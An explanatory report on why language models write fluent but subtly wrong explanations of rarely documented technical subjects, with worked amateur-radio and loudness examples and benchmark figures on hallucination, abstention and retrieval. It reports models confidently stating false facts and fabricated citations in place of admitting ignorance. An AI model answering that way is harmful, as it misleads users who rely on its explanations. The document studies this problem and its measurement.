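# Detecting fluent but subtly wrong AI explanations in niche technical subjects

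## What does a fluent but subtly wrong explanation look like?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write explanations of almost any technical subject. When a subject is well documented, the explanation draws on thousands of published accounts, and many readers could correct it. Psychoacoustics (the study of how people perceive sound), amateur radio and the smaller branches of engineering have fewer published accounts, some of which contain errors, and few people know these subjects well. An explanation of one of them can be well organized and correct in most of its sentences but wrong in the most important one.

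A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a passage of text. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the parameters hold grammar, style and many facts, though not as a list that anyone could look up. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, explains that the expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to how often the fact occurs in the training text. A rare fact therefore produces few adjustments, and more common material can overwrite them. The style of a confident technical explanation, by contrast, is common throughout the training text.

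Rare facts of this sort make up **long-tail knowledge**, named after the long tail of rarely mentioned facts on a graph that ranks facts by frequency. Researchers have no agreed definition. Badhe and colleagues include niche expertise, rare names, small languages and thinly recorded history. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering rare questions with the help of retrieved documents, uses a stricter test: a question is long-tail if its subject appears no more often than a set threshold. Counting subjects works for a question about a minor politician's birthplace, but it works less well for explanations, where a common subject can involve rare facts. For example, "standing wave ratio" is a common phrase in radio writing, but the condition under which a familiar statement about it holds may be rarely mentioned. For explanations, the better definition is facts that appear in few documents, however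 common the words. Common facts have also become a weak test. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that the best models increasingly give the same standard answers to questions about them, and it uses rarely documented facts for that reason.

A **subtle error** is a false statement, wrong cause or missing condition that leaves an explanation readable and plausible but misleads whoever relies on it. It does more damage in an **essential claim**, which is one whose falsity would make the conclusion or the advice wrong. For example, an explanation of hearing that gives the wrong year for a standard may still give sound advice about earplugs, but the wrong relation between decibels and loudness could make that advice wrong. The safe alternative is **abstention**, in which the model declines to answer or replies that it does not know. Badhe and colleagues report that on rare topics models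 often produce fluent false statements instead, and experiments have measured how often this happens.

An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. Suppose someone asks whether a matching unit, an adjustable circuit between a radio transmitter and its cable, will let the transmitter deliver full power into a badly matched antenna. "Yes" is usually right. "Yes, because it removes the reflections from the cable" gives a false reason, since the antenna is still mismatched to the cable and still causes reflections. A test that grades only the answer would miss this error. But a reader may apply the false reason to another problem, such as a long cable with high losses, and wrongly conclude that a matching unit at the transmitter can prevent the extra heating that reflections cause in the cable.

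### The main kinds of subtle error

Subtle errors are much older than language models. *Facts About SWR, Reflected Power, and Power Transfer on Real Transmission Lines* (Stearns, 2010), a seminar for radio amateurs, collects several from hobby magazines and books under the label "Myths and Bloopers". The dropped condition and the confused quantities in the table below come from that collection. The wrong cause is based on a case in *Understanding SWR by Example* (Walraven, 2006), an article in the magazine of the ARRL, the American association of radio amateurs. The outdated standard is one that *Practical Ranges of Loudness Levels of Various Types of Environmental Noise* (Salomons and Janssen, 2011) compares with its successor. The invented detail is a hypothetical example.

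| Kind | Example | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cause | The meter at the transmitter shows almost no reflection, so the antenna must be well matched. | A long, lossy cable absorbs the reflection and gives the same reading with no antenna at all. |
| Dropped condition | The impedance of a two-wire line approaches 83 ohms as the wires come together. | It approaches zero. The formula behind the 83 works only for widely spaced wires. |
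| Confused quantities | Return loss is 20 times the reflection coefficient. | It is 20 times the logarithm of the coefficient, with the sign reversed. |
| Outdated standard | The curves in ISO 226:1987 show how loud a bass tone sounds. | A 2003 edition replaced them, with considerably steeper curves below 1,000 Hz. |
| Invented detail | Clause 7.4 of the standard sets the limit. | The standard has no clause 7.4. |

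Dropped conditions deserve the most suspicion, because the sentence that remains is often a true one from a textbook. Even specialists drop them. Walter Maxwell wrote a series on reflections for the ARRL's magazine between 1973 and 1976, which ARRL's *Walt Maxwell, W2DU (SK), Wrote Reflections* (2012) calls ground-breaking. Yet Stearns lists a passage from Maxwell's later book among the bloopers. A 1932 theorem states that a chain of lossless circuits matched for greatest power transfer at one junction is matched at every junction. Maxwell left out the word "lossless" and applied the theorem to a cable with a loss of 1 dB. By Stearns's analysis, the load in Maxwell's example was not matched, and 0.2 dB of avoidable loss remained.

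### A radio example: does a 3:1 standing wave ratio waste a quarter of the power?

In an amateur station a cable, the feed line, carries power from the transmitter to the antenna. Every line has a characteristic impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a wave that travels along it, and for common coaxial cable this is 50 ohms. An antenna with a different impedance reflects part of the wave. Suppose a newcomer asks what a standing wave ratio (SWR) of 3:1 at the antenna means, and gets these four sentences:

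1. The SWR compares the highest voltage along the feed line with the lowest.
2. At 3:1 the antenna reflects half the voltage and a quarter of the power.
3. That quarter is lost, so a 100-watt transmitter puts only 75 watts into the antenna.
4. Adjusting the antenna to 1:1 recovers the missing 25 watts.

The first two sentences are sound. Let |Γ| be the reflection coefficient, the size of the reflected voltage as a fraction of the forward voltage. Where the two waves add, the voltage is proportional to 1 + |Γ|; where they oppose each other, to 1 − |Γ|. The ratio, which Stiles (2012), in *Return Loss and VSWR*, gives as the definition in a set of university lecture notes, is

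SWR = (1 + |Γ|) / (1 − |Γ|), so |Γ| = (SWR − 1) / (SWR + 1) = (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5.

Power goes with the square of voltage, so the reflected share is 0.5² = 0.25. Walraven has the same 50% and 25% in a table of reflections. (The table has a slip of its own one row down, where it puts the reflected voltage at 4:1 at 56%. The formula gives 60%, and only 60% squares to the 36% of power in the next column.)

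The error in sentence 3 is the phrase "is lost". A matching unit at the transmitter sends the returning wave back to the antenna, together with the new forward wave. Walraven explains that on a line without losses, this repeats until the antenna has radiated all the power. A real line turns some power into heat on every pass, and the reflected part makes extra passes. The extra heat from those passes is the only power lost because of the mismatch, apart from any loss in the matching unit.

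The size of the cost follows from some bookkeeping. Let P be the forward power at the transmitter end, and let a be the factor by which one pass through the line reduces power, so that a = 10^(matched loss/10), where the matched loss is the line's loss in decibels with a perfectly matched antenna. Then P/a arrives at the antenna, which reflects |Γ|²P/a, and |Γ|²P/a² gets back to the transmitter end. The line takes in P − |Γ|²P/a² on balance, and the antenna keeps (P/a)(1 − |Γ|²). Dividing the first by the second gives

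total loss = 10 log10[(a² − |Γ|²) / (a(1 − |Γ|²))].

This is the formula in the *ARRL Antenna Book*, the standard handbook, which Stearns (2014), in *A Transmission Line Power Paradox and Its Resolution*, reproduces and derives. For a line that loses 1 dB when matched, a = 1.259 and a² = 1.585, so

total loss = 10 log10[(1.585 − 0.25) / (1.259 × 0.75)] = 10 log10(1.414) ≈ 1.5 dB.

The line would have lost 1 dB anyway, and the mismatch costs about 0.5 dB more. Of 100 watts, 71 reach the antenna instead of 79. Sentence 4 promised 25 watts and the adjustment yields 9. The same formula gives these results for other lines, all with a ratio of 3:1 at the antenna and 100 watts going in:

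| Line loss when matched | Total loss at 3:1 | Extra loss from the mismatch | Watts at the antenna, matched | Watts at the antenna, 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 0 dB | 0 dB | 100 | 100 |
| 0.33 dB | 0.53 dB | 0.20 dB | 93 | 89 |
| 1 dB | 1.50 dB | 0.50 dB | 79 | 71 |
| 3 dB | 3.97 dB | 0.97 dB | 50 | 40 |
| 10 dB | 11.24 dB | 1.24 dB | 10 | 7.5 |

The second row is realistic, since *Coupling the Line to the Antenna*, a handbook chapter, gives 0.33 dB as the matched loss of 100 feet of a common cable at 3.5 MHz. The 3 dB row agrees with Urgent Communications' *SWR, impedance and line loss*, which tracks the power back and forth along the line and also gets 40 watts. The last row shows that the 25% figure in the false sentence is an upper limit, which only very lossy cable approaches. As the line's matched loss increases, the extra loss rises toward 1.25 dB, a quarter of the power that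 would otherwise have arrived, because hardly any of the reflected wave is left to make a second trip.

Measurements confirm this. In *The myth of reflected power*, the radio amateur IZ2UUF connected a 270-ohm resistor, which reflects 47% of the power, to a short cable with a matched loss of 0.47 dB. If reflected power were lost power, the mismatch alone would have caused a loss of 2.8 dB. The total measured loss was 1.11 dB, close to the handbook formula's prediction of about 1.17 dB. Adding a matching unit left the cable loss almost unchanged at 1.13 dB, and the unit itself dissipated only 0.04 dB, although IZ2UUF warns that it can lose more with other mismatches.

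The handbook formula also depends on a condition that is easy to leave out. Stearns points out that its derivation takes delivered power to be forward power minus reflected power, which is true for an idealized "distortionless" line but not for lines in general. On a short 50-ohm cable whose losses are mostly in the copper, loads of 5 ohms and 500 ohms both produce a ratio of 10:1, so the formula gives the same loss for both. The 5-ohm load causes more loss because it draws a larger current near the end of the line. The meter's position also matters, because the ratio on a lossy line falls from the antenna to the transmitter. A reading of 3:1 at the transmitter end of the 1 dB line means about 4.4:1 at the antenna and a total loss of 1.9 dB.

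A newcomer has little reason to doubt sentence 3, because it follows two true sentences and its arithmetic is correct. The station's meter also seems to confirm it. Ham Radio Today (1983) described an SWR meter at 3:1 as correctly indicating a "25% power loss", then called the figure irrelevant as a bald statement. Reputable reference works use similar wording. The handbook chapter *Transmission Lines* compares the reflected power to something that bounces off a wall and starts back toward the source, which is accurate but sounds like waste to anyone who stops reading there. A real quantity called mismatch loss also comes to 25% at this ratio, but it measures how far a laboratory-style source with a fixed 50-ohm resistance falls short of its maximum output when nothing corrects the mismatch. The missing power is "simply not generated", according to IZ2UUF.

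Following the advice in sentence 4 won't expose the error either, because adjusting the antenna does no harm and improves the meter reading. An amateur who spends a weekend on the roof to gain half a decibel can't hear that the work made no difference. Walraven judges even 0.9 dB unnoticeable on the air under most conditions.

### A hearing example: does 3 dB more sound twice as loud?

The second example is shorter and, for a reader without training, probably harder to catch. Suppose the explanation reads:

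1. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so small differences in level stand for large differences in sound.
2. An increase of 3 dB doubles the sound power.
3. A machine at 83 dB is therefore twice as loud as a similar one at 80 dB.
4. Buying the quieter machine will halve the noise that workers hear.

Sentence 2 is correct. A difference in decibels is 10 log10 of the power ratio, so a 3-decibel increase multiplies the power by 10^(3/10), or about 1.995. The technical manual of OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, has the same rule (OSHA, 2022). The error begins with "therefore" in sentence 3, because doubling the power, a physical quantity, does not double the loudness, which is a sensation.

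To measure loudness, researchers ask listeners to compare sounds. The results for a tone of 1,000 Hz fit a power law in which loudness grows as sound power raised to about 0.3. Doubling the power thus multiplies loudness by 2^0.3, or 1.23, so the louder machine sounds about a quarter louder, and going from 83 to 80 dB reduces loudness by about a fifth. Doubling the loudness requires a power ratio of 2^(1/0.3), which is almost exactly ten, or 10 dB. Salomons and Janssen give the equivalent rule that each 10 phons doubles the loudness, where the phon is a unit of loudness level that equals the decibel level for a 1,000 Hz tone. In *"Rule of Thumb" for Loudness*, a university reference page, Nave gives the example that ten violins sound twice as loud as one, but warns against treating the rule as strict.

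The warning is needed because "10 dB doubles loudness" can also be stated without its condition. At 125 Hz the exponent is nearer 0.4, according to *Spectro-Temporal Weighting of Loudness*, so about 7.5 dB doubles loudness. At 31 Hz Salomons and Janssen find an exponent of about 0.6, which lowers the figure to 5 dB, so even in the deepest bass 3 dB is not enough. Machines also make broadband noise instead of pure tones, and two machines with the same meter reading can differ in loudness if one spreads its sound over a wider band of frequencies. In Salomons and Janssen's calculations, the difference reached 15 to 20 phons for noise without much bass, or roughly three to four times the loudness.

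A newcomer who tries to confirm sentence 3 will find something that resembles it. Montgomery County's *Occupational Noise Exposure*, an official safety text, explains that under one recommended limit every 3 dB increase "doubles the amount of the noise" and halves the permitted exposure time. This is a sensible rule about accumulated sound energy, not loudness, but "amount of noise" could mean either. Michigan State University's *Changes in loudness* lists the two doublings on adjacent lines, 3 dB for intensity and 10 dB for perceived loudness, but few pages do this.

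An attentive outsider could start to doubt the radio claim by asking where the missing 25 watts went, since energy cannot disappear. No similar question helps with the loudness claim, because its arithmetic is right, it breaks no law of physics, and the evidence against it comes from listening experiments that a newcomer has probably never heard of.

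## How much less accurate are models on rarely documented facts?

The best evidence that rarity causes errors comes from models that are now obsolete, because the developers of today's leading models keep their training text private. Several older models were released with their training text, and Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used that text to count the documents relevant to many thousands of quiz questions.

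### Counting the documents behind a fact

The count relies on entity linking, in which software identifies the people, places and things mentioned in a text and gives each a standard identifier. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the software finds Dante Alighieri in the question and Florence in the answer. A training document counts as relevant if it mentions both. Running the software over 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The count is rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had something useful.

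Even so, accuracy closely followed the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an openly published model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant, and over 55% when about 10,000 were. For rare facts, only documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer mattered. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, accuracy was unrelated to how many mentioned the subject or how many mentioned the answer.

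Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare questions simply because those questions are harder. They found that people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since finding an answer on a page is a different task from remembering it. For a stronger check, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a large collection of web pages, chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the collection) and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had once had many relevant documents, but barely changed on the rare ones, which the first model had already answered badly.

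Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger models or more training text would solve the problem. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM. The same facts also tended to be rare in all five of the separately gathered text collections they compared, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97, so adding another collection would mostly repeat what the others already had.

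The forecast extrapolates from a single family of similarly trained models, and it now looks too pessimistic. Current models answer most of a much harder set of questions with far fewer parameters than it called for. Larger models still tend to do better, though. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked 20 models to list facts about randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects. Among the ten models with published sizes, a combined score for accuracy and coverage rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, with a correlation of 0.85. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but did worse than a Gemma model with 12 billion.

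### The gap in newer models

Outsiders cannot count how many of a commercial model's training documents cover a subject, so newer studies use the subject's popularity instead. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. It ranks the members of each class by their English Wikipedia page views in 2024 and divides each ranking into three tiers with equal total views. Views are so concentrated that the top tier of rivers holds only 81 of about 41,000.

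Three models then wrote a short account of each entity. Software split every account into 25 to 30 separate statements, and a small language model judged whether Wikipedia supported each one. The factuality score is the share of statements with support. These are the English scores for GPT-5, the strongest of the three, first with only the entity's own page as evidence and then with Wikipedia search results added:

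| Subject | Well known, own page | Obscure, own page | Well known, with search results | Obscure, with search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Disasters | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Car models | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Scores for the middle tier fell in between every time. Two much smaller models, from the Llama and Qwen families, did worse throughout, and their scores on obscure rivers were less than half their scores on well-known ones.

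GPT-5 wrote almost as much about the obscure rivers as about the famous ones, averaging 27 statements compared with 30. An account of an obscure river therefore contained about 14 unsupported statements, compared with 8 for a famous one, and a reader could not detect the difference from the length of the text.

A statement marked "unsupported" may still be true, since obscure rivers tend to have thin Wikipedia pages. When search results are added as evidence, the gap between the tiers shrinks from 24 points to 13 for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters and from 14 to 8 for cars, mostly because scores for well-known entities fall. Extra evidence shouldn't remove support that a statement already had, so the fall suggests that the checking model makes more mistakes when it has more to read. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but some gap remains on either measure.

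Braslavski and colleagues avoided the problem in one check by comparing the river lengths in the accounts with those in Wikidata, a public database. GPT-5's figures were off by an average of 17% for obscure rivers, 4% for the middle tier and 10% for well-known ones. Wikidata has errors too, such as listing the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long when Wikipedia has 156. All these figures probably understate how inaccurate models are on truly obscure subjects, because the test leaves out entities whose pages are too short to check against.

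Programming languages give a comparison closer to niche engineering. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, asked models for help in Python, which is everywhere, and in R, Scala and Elixir, which have less written about them. A typical request was for five Scala libraries that keep a cluster of computers synchronized by a particular method. A response failed if it contained a software package, function or option that does not exist. These are the percentages of responses that failed, without web search:

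| Model | Python | R | Scala | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 28.7 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.3 | 21.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 30.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 23.3 |

Python had the lowest failure rate in 15 of the 17 configurations that Fan and colleagues ran. It tied with R for Gemini 3 Pro and came second to R, by less than a point, for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. How much a less common language raises the failure rate varies greatly between models. GPT-5 failed more than twice as often in Elixir as in Python, but Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate was only three points higher, so results from one model don't reliably predict another's.

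Fan and colleagues also asked models short questions about both obscure and made-up items, such as the dimensions of a little-known artwork or the identifier of a paper with fewer than 50 citations. Models declined to answer more often when the item was made up, and tended to guess when it was real but obscure. They don't always decline, however. Giordano and Razniewski got 213 statements from GPT-5.4 about 22 of 100 nonexistent entities. Still, models seem more likely to get niche subjects wrong than nonexistent ones, because they have seen niche subjects often enough to recognize them but not often enough to get the details right.

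### Separating ignorance from guessing

A low accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model declines to answer or makes something up when it lacks a fact. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, scores the two behaviors separately.

The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities, and science and engineering. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, such as official documentation. It then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous, too easy for current models or answerable only by someone looking at a particular page. Each question has a single short answer. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, the answer is 24.8. A grading model marks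 "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect and an admission of uncertainty as an abstention. The models under test have no search tools and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. The three measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

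**hallucination rate** = i / (p + i + a).

The net score runs from −100 to 100, with wrong answers subtracting as much as right answers add. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. Despite its name, it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that gets 98 questions right and 2 wrong, and never abstains, has a hallucination rate of 100%.

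In the first results, published by Jackson and colleagues in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best net score was 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%, respectively.

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 in October 2026, after removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones and correcting faulty ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a page on its methods, the new version has 3,000 questions, all private. This guards against **test leakage**, in which test questions and answers appear in training data and inflate scores. Across 86 models, average net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, so leakage had probably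 done little harm so far.

On November 1, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with a net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%). Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on its predecessor, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 in a year understates the improvement.

The published figures also allow a reader to work out how often each model was wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46. Since the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, 68 − 46 = 22% of its responses were wrong. Another 32% were not correct in total, a figure that includes those 22%, so its hallucination rate was 22/32, or about 69%. (Rounding in the published scores leaves a range of roughly 65% to 73%.) For Gemini 4 Carbon the published figures are the net score of 54 and a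 hallucination rate of 11%, so

c − i = 54 and i = 0.11 × (100 − c), which gives c ≈ 59 and i ≈ 5.

| Share of responses | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Incorrect | 22% | 5% |
| Abstained or partly correct | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Incorrect, among answers either right or wrong | 24% | 7% |

The last row matters most to someone who has just received an answer. On these questions, about one in four definite answers from Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong, compared with one in fourteen from Gemini 4 Carbon, although Claude answered more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its accuracy was limited. Its net score was outside the top three and so no higher than 46, which, combined with that hallucination rate, implies an accuracy of at most about 48%.

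These percentages don't apply to everyday questions, because the question-writing agent kept the ones that models found difficult. A difficult question also isn't necessarily about a rare fact, and the test doesn't include document counts or page views for each question. The test is a good measure of whether a model abstains when it lacks a fact, but only an indirect measure of how accuracy falls as facts become rarer.

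### Where popularity fails to predict errors

In two recent results, models were not always more accurate on more popular subjects. The first is from an additional experiment by Giordano and Razniewski, who sorted 600 Wikipedia subjects into three popularity groups by the number of statements Wikidata holds about them. Each model listed facts about each subject, and a second model checked a sample against Wikipedia and web pages. For GPT-5.4, the share of its statements that were supported fell from 69% to 64% to 62% as subjects became more popular. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share rose from 37% to 43% to 48%. Llama 4 Scout showed no clear trend.

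The likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 could choose which facts to include. It was told to list everything it knew, but the suggested length was 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for others, and an empty list was allowed. A model can be very accurate about an obscure subject if it lists only the facts it is most likely to get right. The longer lists for popular subjects probably include facts it is more likely to get wrong. GPT-5.4 covered 34% of the reference facts for the least popular group and 47% for the most popular, which fits this explanation.

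The result also has three limitations. Each percentage comes from a sample of 500 statements, so chance could move it by about four points either way. The selection rules excluded short articles, so the "unpopular" group is less obscure than the bottom tier of rivers. Most of the unsupported statements may also be true. In the main experiment, the evidence supported 67% of GPT-5.4's statements and contradicted fewer than 5%, and the checker could not classify the rest.

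When someone asks why a particular antenna malfunctions, the question determines which facts the answer needs, so the model can't just pick the facts it is most likely to get right. The pattern in the river accounts is therefore probably a better guide to niche explanations than GPT-5.4's careful lists.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,925 questions about scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules out one of them. Without search tools, the error rates of eight model configurations ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. The errors do not appear to come from models simply choosing the more famous name. Every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, as measured by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia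 page. GPT-5.2 at its higher reasoning setting, for example, erred on 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the others.

A bias toward famous names does not explain the errors, but fame may still help models answer correctly. When at least one of the two scientists was in the top 1% for fame, all eight configurations did better, and the error rate of GPT-5.2 at the higher setting fell from 10.9% to 5.1%. A model with a lot of information about one candidate can presumably rule that person in or out more easily.

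Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding facts separately. GPT-5.2 at the higher setting answered both of these simpler questions correctly in 53% of the cases where it had chosen the wrong scientist. No count of documents would have predicted those errors, because the model could recall the facts but did not use them.

### What looking things up changes

A model that lacks a fact can be given a text that contains it, a method called retrieval. Kandpal and colleagues tested two forms of retrieval on older models. Supplying the Wikipedia passage with the answer raised accuracy greatly, most of all for rare facts. Supplying the three best matches from an ordinary keyword search also helped most on rare facts, though the search was somewhat less likely to find the right passage when few documents covered the fact. On the scientist questions, when Hu and colleagues put both scientists'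 profiles into the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst error rate was 3.4%.

Those are favorable conditions, since someone else had made sure the right text was in front of the model or nearby. Fan and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary use, where the model runs its own web searches. Besides the programming questions, their benchmark covers legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and it requires a citation for every factual claim. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. A judging system then looks up the citations, reads the full text where it can, and fails a claim if the source is not as described or does not support it. The hallucination rate here is the share of checked claims that fail (for programming, the share of responses), which is quite different from the measure in AA-Omniscience. The rates look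 alarming because a true statement with a wrong citation counts as a hallucination.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
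| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2, but Claude's programming answers and GPT-5.2's legal answers got slightly worse.

For research papers, search also cut faulty references by a larger proportion than claims that the cited source did not support. GPT-5.2's faulty references fell from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, and its unsupported claims from 73.8% to 51.6%. Claude's faulty references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues attribute some of the remaining errors to papers that exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from a search result. The model then has only a title and perhaps an abstract, and it fills in the rest. Much specialist knowledge in small fields is in such files or in printed handbooks that search cannot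 reach.

On about 120 claims, the judging system agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, and the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The rates above could therefore be off by several points, but that is hardly enough to close the gap between how often the cited sources are real and how often they support what the model wrote. A reader who only checks that a cited paper exists and has a suitable title will miss most of the failures that remain after a search.

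In the three subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose from the first answer in a conversation to the third. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers reappeared later in the conversation, because a model's input includes its earlier answers. In programming, hallucination rates fell, apparently because follow-up questions there tend to narrow the task.

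### From short answers to explanations

Most of the figures so far come from questions with a single short answer or from accounts that software has split into separate statements. Both formats make grading manageable, and both show whether a model has a fact and, if it doesn't, whether its answer indicates that. Of the five kinds of subtle error in the radio and hearing examples, these formats best suit invented details, outdated standards and confused quantities. For example, a question about a clause number or the current edition of a standard has one answer.

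A model can give a wrong cause or drop a condition even when it knows the facts involved. For example, it can give the reflected share of the power correctly every time and still write that this share is lost. Models failed in the same way in tests on the scientist questions, where they knew each relevant fact but made mistakes when they had to apply the facts together.

Splitting an explanation into statements does not solve this either. The factuality score counts supported statements and ignores omissions. If an explanation repeats a textbook theorem about matched circuits but omits the word "lossless", a checker may well find support for it in a loosely worded encyclopedia article. The score also gives every statement the same weight, so an error in the essential claim lowers it no more than an error in a date does.

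It is hard to tell whether scores on short questions overstate or understate the accuracy of explanations. An explanation usually depends on several facts. Suppose it needs five, and a model is wrong on 7% of the questions it chooses to answer, as Gemini 4 Carbon was on its difficult test. If the errors are independent, all five facts will be right in 0.93^5, or about 70%, of explanations. Real errors tend to cluster, because a model builds on what it has already written, so more explanations would be free of errors and the rest would contain more. Explanations also include many easy facts, and the model can avoid some difficult ones, both of which should make explanations more accurate than a test of hard questions suggests. Braslavski and colleagues call the relation between accuracy on short answers and accuracy in longer texts unclear. Until someone measures it for a given subject, scores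 on short questions can help compare models and judge how readily they guess, but they cannot be converted into the share of explanations that contain a serious error.

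## Why does a model explain what it does not know?

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that base models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open. Yet they make up specific facts. A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur throughout the training text, but many facts follow no pattern it could learn.

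### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call a fact arbitrary if it can't be worked out from the rest of the training text, and systematic if it follows from a rule. The year *The Shining* came out, an example from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), is arbitrary, so a model can learn it only by repetition. The share of power that an antenna reflects at a standing wave ratio of 3:1 is systematic because it follows from a formula. The loudness exponent of about 0.4 at 125 Hz is close to arbitrary because it comes from listening tests.

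The argument is about arbitrary facts, and it starts from an old method of estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements from radio logbooks about who contacted whom on which night, and 200 of them appear exactly once. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that no copy of it remains among the other 999. By the same reasoning, the next logbook statement has about a 20% chance of being new.

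The second ingredient is **calibration**, the match between confidence and the share of correct answers. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. A text-writing model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear in real text about that often, on average. Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration. Unseen statements make up about 20% of real logbook text, so a calibrated model has to give them about 20% of its probability and will write one about 20% of the time. Nearly all of the unseen statements it writes will be false, because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones.

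The model may reproduce all 200 one-off statements correctly. They matter only because we can estimate from their number how many other facts the training text left out.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one such fact, that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, and that no unseen statement looks much more likely to be true than the others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". In their version each question has one right answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. With a probability of at least 99%,

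error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training text, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and the model is perfectly calibrated, then

error rate ≥ 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0 = 0.18.

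At least 18% of the model's responses about birthdays would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can have an error rate of only about 20% here, so the bound cannot be raised much. But for a subject with only 10,000 training examples, the third term alone is 0.90 and the bound drops below zero. The theorem does not guarantee a minimum error rate for a small subject considered by itself, though the reasoning behind it is still a reason to expect errors there.

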